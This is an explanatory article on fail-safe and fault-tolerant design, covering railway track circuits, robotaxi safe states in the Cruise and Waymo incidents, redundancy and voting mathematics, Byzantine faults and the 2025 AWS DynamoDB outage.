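# Fail-safe and fault-tolerant design, and the limits of anticipating failure in complex and AI-enabled systems

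## What fail-safe means

In a fail-safe design, a failure that the designers anticipated leads to a state that does little or no harm. Examples include an elevator brake that engages when the cable snaps and a railway signal that drops to "stop" when it loses power. Engineers have built such devices since the nineteenth century, and the devices work well against the failures their builders had in mind. It is harder to determine how much they protect against failures that nobody listed in advance, and the difficulty has grown as systems have gained more software, more interacting parts and, lately, components whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules.

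Garner (2010), in *Failsafe*, a commentary from the safety office of a US Air Force missile wing, lists Merriam-Webster's three senses of the adjective *fail-safe*, which do not agree with one another. It can describe something with a feature that automatically counteracts "an anticipated possible source of failure", or a safeguard that keeps a bomber from continuing its mission. It can also mean "having no chance of failure", as in a fashion magazine's description of a little black dress.

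In engineering, a fail-safe design can still fail, but it has a feature that counteracts the effects of the failure. Engineers assume that a part such as a cable will break, then ask what happens next. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary defines the term as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure" (Electropedia, *fail-safe*, 2015). An oil-industry standard, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Fail-Safe System*, sets a weaker condition, that the design has reduced the effect of dangerous failures "as far as practically possible".

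Engineers were building fail-safe devices before the word existed. Around 1870 the American engineer William Robinson built an automatic railway signal in which a broken wire would make the signal show a clear line even with a train on it. In 1872 he replaced the circuit with one in which a broken wire makes the signal show "stop". Reitan (2021), in *"Fail-Safe" (adj.) 1931*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found the word in a 1931 General Electric advertisement for a furnace regulator. During the Cold War, the word came to describe a procedure for American nuclear bombers. Bombers that received an attack order were to fly to a point outside Soviet airspace and wait there for a confirming order. Without it they would neither arm their bombs nor go further, so a lost radio link or a single mistaken order could not by itself start a war.

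### Fault, error, failure, hazard

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual technical distinction comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sums up more than two decades of committee work on terminology. For example, a furnace regulator might measure a room's temperature, store the reading, and open or close the furnace dampers to match.

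A crack in the thermometer's wiring is a *fault*, the defect or outside cause that starts the trouble. The fault is dormant while the wire still conducts. When the crack opens, the regulator registers 5 degrees in a room that is at 20. That wrong reading is an *error*, an incorrect state inside the system. The error may go no further, for instance if a fresh reading replaces it before the regulator acts. But if the regulator opens the dampers and the house overheats, the people inside are not getting the service they should, which is a *failure*. The chain repeats at each level, so the thermometer's failure is a fault in the heating system that contains it.

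A *failure mode* is one particular way of failing. The regulator could leave the dampers open, leave them shut, swing between the two, or respond too late. Some of these failures are far more harmful than others. Dampers stuck shut leave the house cold, while dampers stuck open could cause a fire. Safety engineers use the term *hazard* for a state of the system that leads to harm when certain conditions around it are also present. An overheated furnace is a hazard because it can start a fire if something flammable is next to it.

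A hazard can arise even when every part works. If the regulator's written specification sets the maximum temperature too high, the device can comply and still overheat the house. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure caused by a fault in the specification, and note that people may recognise it only after seeing the consequences.

The paper defines a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor "to an acceptable extent". A failure is minor if its harm is about equal to the benefit of the working service, and catastrophic if its harm is orders of magnitude greater. The definition is deliberately a matter of degree, because the paper's position is that faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally safe.

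### How a track circuit fails safe

The track circuit, which Robinson invented in 1872, is still the clearest example of fail-safe design. Railways around the world use it to establish that a stretch of line is empty.

Engineers divide the railway line into electrically separate sections. A battery at one end of each section applies a low voltage across the two rails. A relay, a switch worked by an electromagnet, connects the rails at the other end. When the section is empty, current runs down one rail, through the relay's coil and back along the other rail. The magnet holds the switch up, and the signal can show "clear" only while the switch is up. When a train enters, its steel wheels and axles connect the rails and give the current a much easier path. The coil loses nearly all its current, the switch drops, and the signal shows "stop".

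If a wire breaks or the battery dies, no current reaches the coil and the switch drops. A broken rail usually has the same effect. Nobody had to design a separate response to each fault, because "clear" needs a continuous supply of current and each of these faults interrupts it. In Robinson's earlier circuit, no power reached the signal while the line was empty, so a broken wire looked the same as an empty line. US federal regulations (eCFR) now require railroads to build every control circuit that affects train safety on the closed-circuit principle.

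Fail-safe design causes some false alarms. For example, a dead battery stops trains on a clear line. Railway engineers call this a right-side failure. They accept such failures, within limits because stopped trains are expensive, in exchange for fewer wrong-side failures, in which the signal shows "clear" when it should not.

### The train that disappears

Wrong-side failures still happen. A relay's contacts can weld together or jam. A failure can also occur when every component is in good order, because the circuit depends on clean metal-to-metal contact between the wheel and the rail.

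An example with invented but plausible values shows how much the circuit depends on that contact. A 1.5-volt battery feeds a 4-ohm relay coil through a 1-ohm resistor that limits the current, with no leakage through the ground. On an empty section the coil gets 1.5 × 4/5, or 1.2 volts. Federal rules, as given in FindLaw's *Shunting sensitivity*, require the relay to drop when a resistance of 0.06 ohm connects the rails of a dry track circuit. Here that connection would cut the coil's voltage to about 0.08 volts, or 7% of normal, and the switch would certainly fall. But if a film of dirt raises the resistance of the path through the train to 5 ohms, the coil gets about 1.03 volts, or 86% of normal. The switch stays up and the signal shows "clear" with a train on the line.

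Fallen leaves produce such a film. Passing wheels crush them into a hard black layer that is very slippery when wet and insulates when dry, according to Rail Engineer's *Collision at Salisbury Tunnel Junction October 2021*. Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, ran track and laboratory trials in 2022 and 2023 to measure the effect. Its *Preventing disruption from autumn leaves* reports that a well-bonded leaf layer kept the voltage high from one train pass to the next. Sand alone caused erratic spikes that disappeared after the first pass, but sand on top of leaves was worse than either. Rust, which is also traditionally blamed, came off very quickly under load. Lighter vehicles were harder to detect than heavy ones.

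On 24 November 2019 a film of this kind nearly caused a collision at a level crossing outside Norwich, in the east of England. The crossing used a newer type of track circuit that estimates a train's distance and speed from the changing electrical signal, but it relied on the same contact between wheel and rail. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Near miss between a passenger train and cars at Norwich Road* (2020), the equipment stopped detecting the approaching train when it was 515 metres away. A timer ran for 16 seconds in case the loss was momentary, and then the barriers rose when the train was about 200 metres away. Two cars drove across, and the train missed the second by less than half a second. Technicians who tested the crossing that evening found it working as designed.

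Two details of the investigation matter for what "anticipated" means. Dirty rails had already caused a right-side failure at the crossing the day before, when the barriers stayed down after a train had passed, so the same kind of dirt could evidently cause either a safe or a dangerous failure. The operator had also just replaced almost its whole fleet on the line. The new trains' unworn wheels all ran on a strip of rail about 4 millimetres wide, while the worn wheels of an older train touched a strip about 16 millimetres wide. Because the old fleet's wheels had worn differently, they had been scrubbing the rails clean, though nobody had planned it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch called the narrow strip an unforeseen consequence of the change.

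The leaf film was already known, but nobody had foreseen that new trains would make it matter more. Even with the film there, the outcome was not inevitable. The standard in force when the crossing was built called for 120 seconds on any such timer, but this one was still set to the manufacturer's default of 16. The railway has since set the timers to 99 seconds, the longest the equipment allows, and added track-mounted switches that the wheels operate mechanically.

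American law acknowledges this gap. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Track circuit requirements*, a railroad commits no violation when sand, rust, dirt or grease prevents the circuit from detecting a train, but where it knows of such conditions it must protect trains by other means. Railroads often do this by giving instructions to the crew. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Bulletin 2025-05* (2025) described a crash in Illinois in which a lone six-axle locomotive hit a pick-up truck, killing one person, at a crossing whose gates and lights had not come on. Preliminary information suggested that the crew had not followed the rules for equipment with too few axles to trigger the warning reliably. The agency called such rules a stopgap. Johnston (2026), in *FRA*, reported that after years of joint study by railroads and the regulator, nobody could yet say why trains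 go undetected more often on some routes than on others. The government has meanwhile awarded $58.8 million for on-board devices to make passenger trains easier to detect.

### Three parts of a fail-safe claim

The track circuit can still be called fail-safe, because it is fail-safe against loss of current. But it is not fail-safe against an insulating film, and the term alone doesn't show the difference. A complete claim has to name the failure, the safe state that follows, and the mechanism that produces that state. The 1931 advertisement included all three: if the electricity fails, the regulator shuts off the heat by closing the dampers.

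Garner recommends going through a system or procedure step by step and asking "what if it fails here?", and gives the elevator brake and the aircraft-carrier landing as examples. Navy pilots land on a carrier at full power so that the aircraft can climb away if the hook misses the arresting cable or the cable breaks. The table below breaks the examples into their parts, and the last column gives a failure that the same mechanism would not handle.

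| Design | Failure | Safe state | Mechanism | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace regulator | Loss of electricity | Heat off | Dampers close automatically | Dampers jam open |
| Elevator brake | Cable breaks | Car stopped in the shaft | Brake engages when the cable breaks | Car descends too fast on an intact cable |
| Carrier landing | Hook misses, or cable breaks | Aircraft climbing away | Full power at touchdown | Engine fails at touchdown |
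| Track circuit | Loss of current | Signal at "stop" | Relay drops | Film insulates the wheels |

The last column could be longer in every row. Hazard analysts fill it in, and a claim that omits any of the other three columns gives them nothing to check. The safe state is the part people most easily take for granted. A note to Electropedia's definition says that safe conditions should be defined for the particular application, and the US rule on ship automation, in eCFR's *Failsafe*, requires an evaluation of each subsystem, system or vessel to find the state with the "least critical consequence". A state chosen this way is still safe only in some respects. The US government's computer-security definition, NIST's *fail safe*, covers damage to specified data, property and life, but states that the same failure might still compromise security.

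### Reliable, inherently safe, fault-tolerant

Fail-safe design is easy to confuse with reliability. Reliability is how long a system keeps working correctly, while safety depends on what happens when it stops. A signal that drops to "stop" every week for no reason is unreliable but quite safe. An elevator with a superb cable and no brake is reliable, but a cable break could kill its passengers. Garner notes that inspecting the cable more often makes a break less likely but does not protect the passengers when one happens. The two aims can also conflict, since each extra condition that drops a signal to "stop" is another way to delay a train.

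Inherent safety means removing a hazard. Replacing a level crossing with a road bridge does this, because cars and trains no longer share the same ground and there is no warning system to fail. But a design is only inherently safe from particular hazards, and the bridge introduces others, such as a lorry going through the parapet onto the line. A fail-safe device leaves the original hazard in place and tries to control what happens when a part fails.

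Fault tolerance means delivering correct service despite faults, usually through redundancy. When a wire breaks, a fail-safe track circuit stops reporting whether the line is clear, and the trains wait. A fault-tolerant circuit would keep reporting because it would have a second path for the current. Designers often want a system to tolerate the first failures and fail safe after that. Avižienis and colleagues note that aerospace specifications combine the requirements this way, with "FO/FO/FS" describing a system that must keep operating after the first and second failures and fail safe at the third.

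## Safe states, and systems that have none

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and hold, in which a particular hazard is absent or acceptably small. Railways have a simple one, because a train can usually stand at a red signal for as long as necessary. Many systems have no safe state this simple. A safe state protects people only if the system can detect when to enter it, reach it, and stay in it.

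A fairground ride can meet all four conditions. *The Principle of Fail-Safe*, a blog post from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes one in which hydraulic cylinders lift children in pods at the ends of whirling arms. The safe state is with the pods at ground level, where staff can get the children out. If the pump quits or a valve part breaks, oil drains from the cylinders and the pods come down. This works without diagnosing the fault, because the pods sink whenever the oil stops holding them up. A limit on how fast the oil drains keeps them from crashing, and gravity then keeps them down.

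### Stopping, and stopping in stages

Engineers have several terms for what a design does when part of it fails, and each term responds to trouble with a different condition.

A *fail-stop* computer halts when it detects an internal error, in a way that the rest of the system can detect. A halted computer is much easier to spot than one that keeps sending plausible wrong numbers. But halting is only safe if the rest of the system can operate without that computer.

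A *fail-soft* system gives up some functions and keeps others, which helps when the safe state takes some effort to reach. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, described five levels of response to faults in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The more ability a car had lost, the less it had to do to reach a safe state. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. With a somewhat worse fault, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. At the third level, it pulled over at the side of the road. At the fourth, a backup driving system slowed the car gradually while steering it away from places such as intersections. At the fifth, the car stopped quickly in its own lane.

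### When no state is safe

No single state of an electric door lock is safe against both fire and theft. Locksmiths call a lock *fail-safe* if it opens when the power goes off, so that people can escape. A *fail-secure* lock stays shut, so that a thief cannot get in by cutting the power. Choosing either lock means putting one hazard ahead of the other. Designers can often avoid the choice, because the people escaping and the thief are on opposite sides of the door. A fail-secure lock with a mechanical handle on the inside lets anyone out and keeps strangers from getting in, but it doesn't work for a prison cell, where the people who would need to escape a fire are the ones the lock is meant to keep in.

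An airliner's safe state is parked on the ground, but over an ocean the nearest runway may be hours away. Designers therefore make it *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps flying after specified failures, such as the loss of one engine. The design covers only those failures, and an aircraft that loses every engine can only glide.

An air defence battery has no state that is always safe. If it holds fire, a missile may reach the people it is protecting. If it fires, it may kill its own side's aircrew, as American Patriot batteries did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Which is safer depends on what the radar has detected, and a fault can hide that, because a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment can look like an enemy. Commanders can make holding fire the default. That is probably right when they expect few missiles, but it relies on a judgement about which hazard is more likely,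 and a missile could still get through.

*Fail-deadly* designs are based on the premise that doing nothing is unsafe. Under the Cold War bomber procedure, bombers that lost radio contact waited outside Soviet airspace, whereas a fail-deadly nuclear system would launch unless it kept receiving proof that no enemy had struck first. Otherwise, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the command posts. But a broken link can look the same as a destroyed command post, so it could also trigger a launch.

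None of these terms covers how long a system can stay in its safe state. On Cruise's scale, a car that had stopped because of a serious fault put itself in Park, switched on its hazard lights and stayed there until a field crew collected it.

### The Cruise collision

The driverless-car industry calls a car's safe state a "minimal risk condition". According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the term overstates the car's safety, because it refers to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but need not minimize it.

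On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds, and Cruise included the analysis in its filing. The table counts time from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

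| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands about 21 feet ahead of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
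| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car was in the right state for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after some collisions and to pull over after others, depending partly on where the impact was. The software estimated where the impact was from its tracking of the object just before the collision. The relevant sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact and selected a pull-over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed where it was, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

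Pulling over makes sense after a scrape in moving traffic, where another vehicle might hit a stationary car, but it is dangerous when someone is trapped underneath. A system with several safe states depends on diagnosing the failure correctly, because a state that is safe for one failure can be harmful for another. The fairground ride avoids this problem because it has one safe state for all the faults its designers considered. The Cruise car had to diagnose the failure immediately after a crash, with a poor view of what it had hit.

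The car never recognised that it was dragging a person. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which its software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that without that response it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff before moving. They connected within seconds, but the car was already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving promptly because the public had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. If so, an attempt to keep traffic clear made another hazard worse.

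Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving system and estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rate, they were more likely than not to drive that far without such a collision, so the absence of one would have been weak evidence that the pull-over was safe.

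Regulators objected largely to what Cruise had left out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose the pull-over. The department said it had learned of the manoeuvre only from another government agency. The lawyers' report in Cruise's filing found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, often over a poor connection, without describing the dragging aloud. Two written crash reports to the federal vehicle-safety agency, NHTSA, also omitted the dragging. Under a later settlement, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting on mileage, software changes and traffic violations. Cruise eventually ceased operations, which Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) traces to the loss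 of its permit.

### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

Waiting for a person to check also has a weakness, which showed two years later in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before going.

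Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the utilities regulator that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and answers slowed, which left some cars standing at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

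Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Not all the stops were at dark lights, and some were due to ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so a dark signal was not usually a problem for them.

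A large fleet can overwhelm the remote staff who help its cars, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and each of 800 cars normally asks for help once an hour. That makes about 13 requests a minute, which the staff answer almost at once. In a power cut, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. If none had to wait, the 800 cars would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. The queue therefore grows until 400 cars are standing still, waiting about 10 minutes each time, and the 400 still driving send only 40 requests a minute. With 200 cars and the same staff, there would be only 20 requests a minute and very little waiting.

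This fits Waymo's account that it introduced the checks during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting a few seconds at an intersection is a sensible precaution for one car, but a whole fleet waiting at once can block the streets that emergency crews need.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency, writing on behalf of the city's emergency services, counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for reporting stuck cars 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, so the hotline was overloaded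 too. The agency warned that its records were incomplete and that the cars' effects were hard to separate from those of the power cut.

The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension did not clear the streets at once, presumably because the cars still had to drive through the same traffic to reach a depot or parking space.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but more cars will then cross without asking for help when the traffic around them is most disorderly. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issues that its rulemaking needed to address. The city disagreed, and SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each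 company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first refused even to give the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said at the time that it was drawing up standards for remote drivers. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

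A fleet can have a safe state of its own, with every car parked out of the way, but reaching it takes time and usable roads. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay on 18 November 2026 during a powerful storm. Forecasters can usually give a company some warning of a storm, but not of a substation fire or an earthquake.

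## How fault tolerance works

An airliner over an ocean has no safe state within reach, so when one part fails, the others have to keep it flying. Fault tolerance makes this possible through redundancy, which is having more parts, information or time than the task needs. Redundancy only helps if the system can use it when a fault appears, and systems often fail to do so.

### From detection to repair

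The furnace regulator with a cracked thermometer wire reads 5 degrees in a room at 20. To tolerate this fault, it first has to *detect* the error. A range check would miss it, since a room can really be at 5 degrees, but a second thermometer reading 20 would reveal it. Next, the regulator has to *contain* the error by keeping the wrong reading from affecting the dampers. It can then *mask* the error, for example by using the middle reading of three thermometers, or *recover* by moving to a state with no detected errors.

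The fault is still there, so the regulator has to *diagnose* it by finding its location and type. It then *reconfigures* itself by ignoring the bad thermometer or switching to a spare, and somebody *repairs* the wire later. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, classes the repair as maintenance rather than fault tolerance because it needs an outside agent.

Some designs skip error detection. A regulator that always uses the middle of three thermometer readings can mask an error, but then nobody learns that a thermometer has failed, and a second failure could leave the regulator with one good reading. Avižienis and colleagues warn that simple masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, so practical systems usually add detection.

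### Comparing and voting

Dionysius Lardner described the basic method in an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. He recommended giving the same computation to separate and independent "computers", then people, and preferably having them use different methods.

Comparing the outputs of two units can reveal an error but not which unit made it, so duplication suits a system that can stop safely when they disagree. With three units, a voter can pass on the answer that at least two of them give. If healthy units can differ slightly, as thermometers do, the voter can take the middle value instead.

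Suppose each unit has a probability R of working throughout a given period. All three work with probability R³, and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The probability that the trio works is the sum:

3R² − 2R³

If R is 0.9, the trio's reliability is 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. If R is 0.5, voting makes no difference. If R is 0.4, the trio's reliability is 0.352, which is worse than a single unit's.

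*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) derives the formula by assuming that the voter never fails and that the three units fail independently. A design mistake common to all three would violate the second assumption.

Voting also works better for short periods than for long ones. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, calculates that if units fail at a constant rate, a trio without repair has an average life a sixth shorter than a single unit's. After one unit fails, both of the others must keep working. But if units last a year on average, a single unit's reliability stays above 95% for about 19 days and the trio's for about 53.

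Lyons and Vanderkulk found that the benefit of voting depends heavily on where it takes place. A computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure has a 37% chance of doing so without failing. Voting among three such computers lowers this to about 31%. But if engineers divide the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, triplicate each one and vote after each trio, the chance rises to 95%. Each module is very reliable over that period, and the computer can survive many faults as long as no two are in the same trio.

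Dividing the computer into more modules helps only up to a point, because voters also fail. With voting circuits that are 99.9% reliable, the highest reliability in their example is 98.8%, with about 1,000 modules and six times the hardware of the original computer. Beyond that, the extra voters lower reliability.

### Spares and coverage

A standby spare takes over when the working unit fails. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's experimental STAR computer, an example in a NASA design document, kept its spares switched off until it found a permanent fault. To bring in a spare, the system must detect the failure, identify the bad unit and restart the work on a good one. *Coverage*, written c, is the probability that all three steps succeed once a fault has occurred.

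Take two units that both run, where one is enough to do the job but a mishandled fault in either brings down the system. The system works if neither unit fails, or if one fails and the system handles the fault correctly:

R² + 2cR(1 − R)

The table uses R = 0.99, so a single unit has a 0.01 chance of failure. The last column extends the same assumptions to three units.

| Coverage | Chance of failure with two units | Chance of failure with three units |
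|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0149 |

With perfect coverage, the second unit makes failure a hundred times less likely. With 90% coverage, failure is only about five times less likely, and about 95% of the remaining risk comes from single faults that the system mishandles. With 50% coverage, the second unit doesn't reduce the risk, because it adds as many fatal faults as it prevents.

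At 90% coverage, a third unit makes the system more likely to fail, because it adds another source of faults that the system might mishandle. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) reports the general result that, with imperfect coverage, redundancy beyond an optimum level increases the chance of failure. Arnold (1973), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had already shown that even a few critical single faults can severely shorten the average time to failure of an otherwise highly reliable duplicated system. Improving coverage often helps more than adding units. In the two-unit example, raising coverage from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of failure to about 0.0003.

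These results depend on a mishandled fault in either unit being fatal. Malaiya gives a different formula for a primary unit with a backup, R + cR(1 − R) when the units are equally reliable. This formula ignores any harm a faulty backup could do before it takes over, so any coverage above zero increases the calculated reliability. Engineers therefore have to ask whether a faulty backup could damage the system.

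### Going back, and giving things up

A system can also use extra time as redundancy, by repeating work. A database might save a copy of its state, a *checkpoint*, every ten minutes. If it detects an error at 10:07, it *rolls back* to the 10:00 copy and repeats the work since then. This works well for temporary faults, such as electrical interference or an unlucky coincidence of timing. But if a programming mistake always produces the same error from the same input, repeating the work will produce the error again. Rollback also fails if the 10:00 copy already contained an undetected error, and it cannot take back cash that a machine has dispensed.

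A system that cannot restore full service can still keep its essential functions, which is called failing soft or *graceful degradation*. A system with three voting units can also degrade when one fails, by continuing with the other two and comparing their outputs. The two remaining units can detect the next error but cannot outvote it, so the system needs a safe way to stop when one occurs.

### When a faulty part sends different messages

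A majority vote is only reliable if all the healthy units work from the same input. A faulty sensor can break this condition by sending different values to different computers. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared this to an army whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors. Engineers now use the term *Byzantine fault* for a fault that makes a part appear different to different observers.

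Three parts are not enough to tolerate one such fault. Suppose a sensor reports whether a valve is open or shut to computers A and B, which then exchange the values they received. A receives "open" from the sensor, but B reports having received "shut". A cannot determine whether B or the sensor is faulty. If B is faulty, A must use the working sensor's value, so A has to use "open" whenever it receives these two reports. But if the sensor is faulty and did send "shut" to B, then B has to use "shut" by the same reasoning, and the two working computers disagree.

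A third computer, C, solves the problem. Each computer passes on the value it received from the sensor to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values. If one computer is faulty, the other two have the sensor's correct value and outvote it. If the sensor is faulty, all three computers are healthy, so they end up with the same three values and reach the same answer.

In general, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 parts. Lamport and colleagues proved this by contradiction. If 3f parts could tolerate f faults, then three machines could each simulate f of the parts. One faulty machine would corrupt at most f simulated parts, so the three machines would tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

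Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. If B passes on a message with the sensor's signature, A can check that the sensor sent it. Two conflicting messages with valid signatures would prove that the sensor is faulty, and both computers could fall back on the same default.

Computers can agree on a wrong value if a faulty sensor sends it to all of them. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommended that a missile defence system have redundant radars as well as redundant computers. They also warned that connecting every computer to the same wire would not ensure that they all read the same value, since some might read a weak signal as a 0 and others as a 1.

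Something close to this happened on 13 May 2008, during fuelling of a Space Shuttle. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, one of the Shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second one disagreed with all the rest, and staff had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two also disagreed with each other, although all four computers were healthy. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that relayed data to them. It weakened some of the signals, and the computers with less sensitive receivers lost them first. According to NASA, four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, but the algorithms for managing them were not correctly designed for it. A synopsis by RVS of a 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll and colleagues describes Byzantine faults in the control system of a fly-by-wire airliner that nearly caused the whole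 type to be grounded.

Every fault-tolerant design therefore needs a statement of how many faults it tolerates, and of what kind.

| Scheme | Tolerates | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Two units with comparison | None, but detects one wrong unit | A safe way to stop |
| Voting among three | One wrong unit | Separate failures, the same input and a working voter |
| One standby spare | One failed unit | Detection and a successful switch |
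| Checkpoint and rollback | Faults that pass | A checkpoint without the error |
| Agreement among four parts, unsigned | One Byzantine fault | Messages that arrive intact from a known sender |

### When error handling causes the failure

The code and circuits that handle faults can themselves be faulty. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines how often this matters in distributed systems, which spread data and work over many machines so that the service keeps running if one fails. It uses a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. In 48 of these failures, all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost data.

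In 92% of these catastrophic failures, compared with 25% of the other failures, the software signalled an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it incorrectly. The code checked for the error in all but one case, so the developers had usually anticipated that something could go wrong but had got the response wrong.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code did nothing or only recorded the error, shut down the whole system for too broad a range of errors, or contained a note such as "TODO" where the response should have been. Code with one such note brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, running the error-handling code even once in a test would have exposed the mistake.

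The remaining 34% were harder to find because the developers had not anticipated the particular situation. In one case, a computer with bad memory reported that almost every block of data it read was corrupt. The central server accepted these reports without checking them and marked good data as lost for everyone.

The sample left out errors that the software handled correctly, since these never became failure reports, so the 92% does not show that most error handling is bad. The sample also came from the bug databases of five open-source systems, and the proportion could be different elsewhere. But the simple mistakes were common outside the sample too. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program to search for them, and in nine systems it found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, along with 115 false alarms. In HBase, a developer had left an error unhandled with the comment "Will never happen", but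 the error could occur if a number grew too large. The researchers also found five empty error handlers in their own program.

### The October 2025 outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a long outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began in its redundant automation. The outage affected Amazon's video and music streaming and disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

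DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Other computers find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how DynamoDB's DNS entries are updated. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one is lost.

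The failure needed two Enactors and unlucky timing:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and started a routine clean-up of old plans.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by now out of date.
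4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and every address in it disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them by hand. Running three Enactors protected the service against the loss of one, but this fault came from how they interacted. A single Enactor could not have overwritten another's work, though the service would have gone without updates whenever it stopped.

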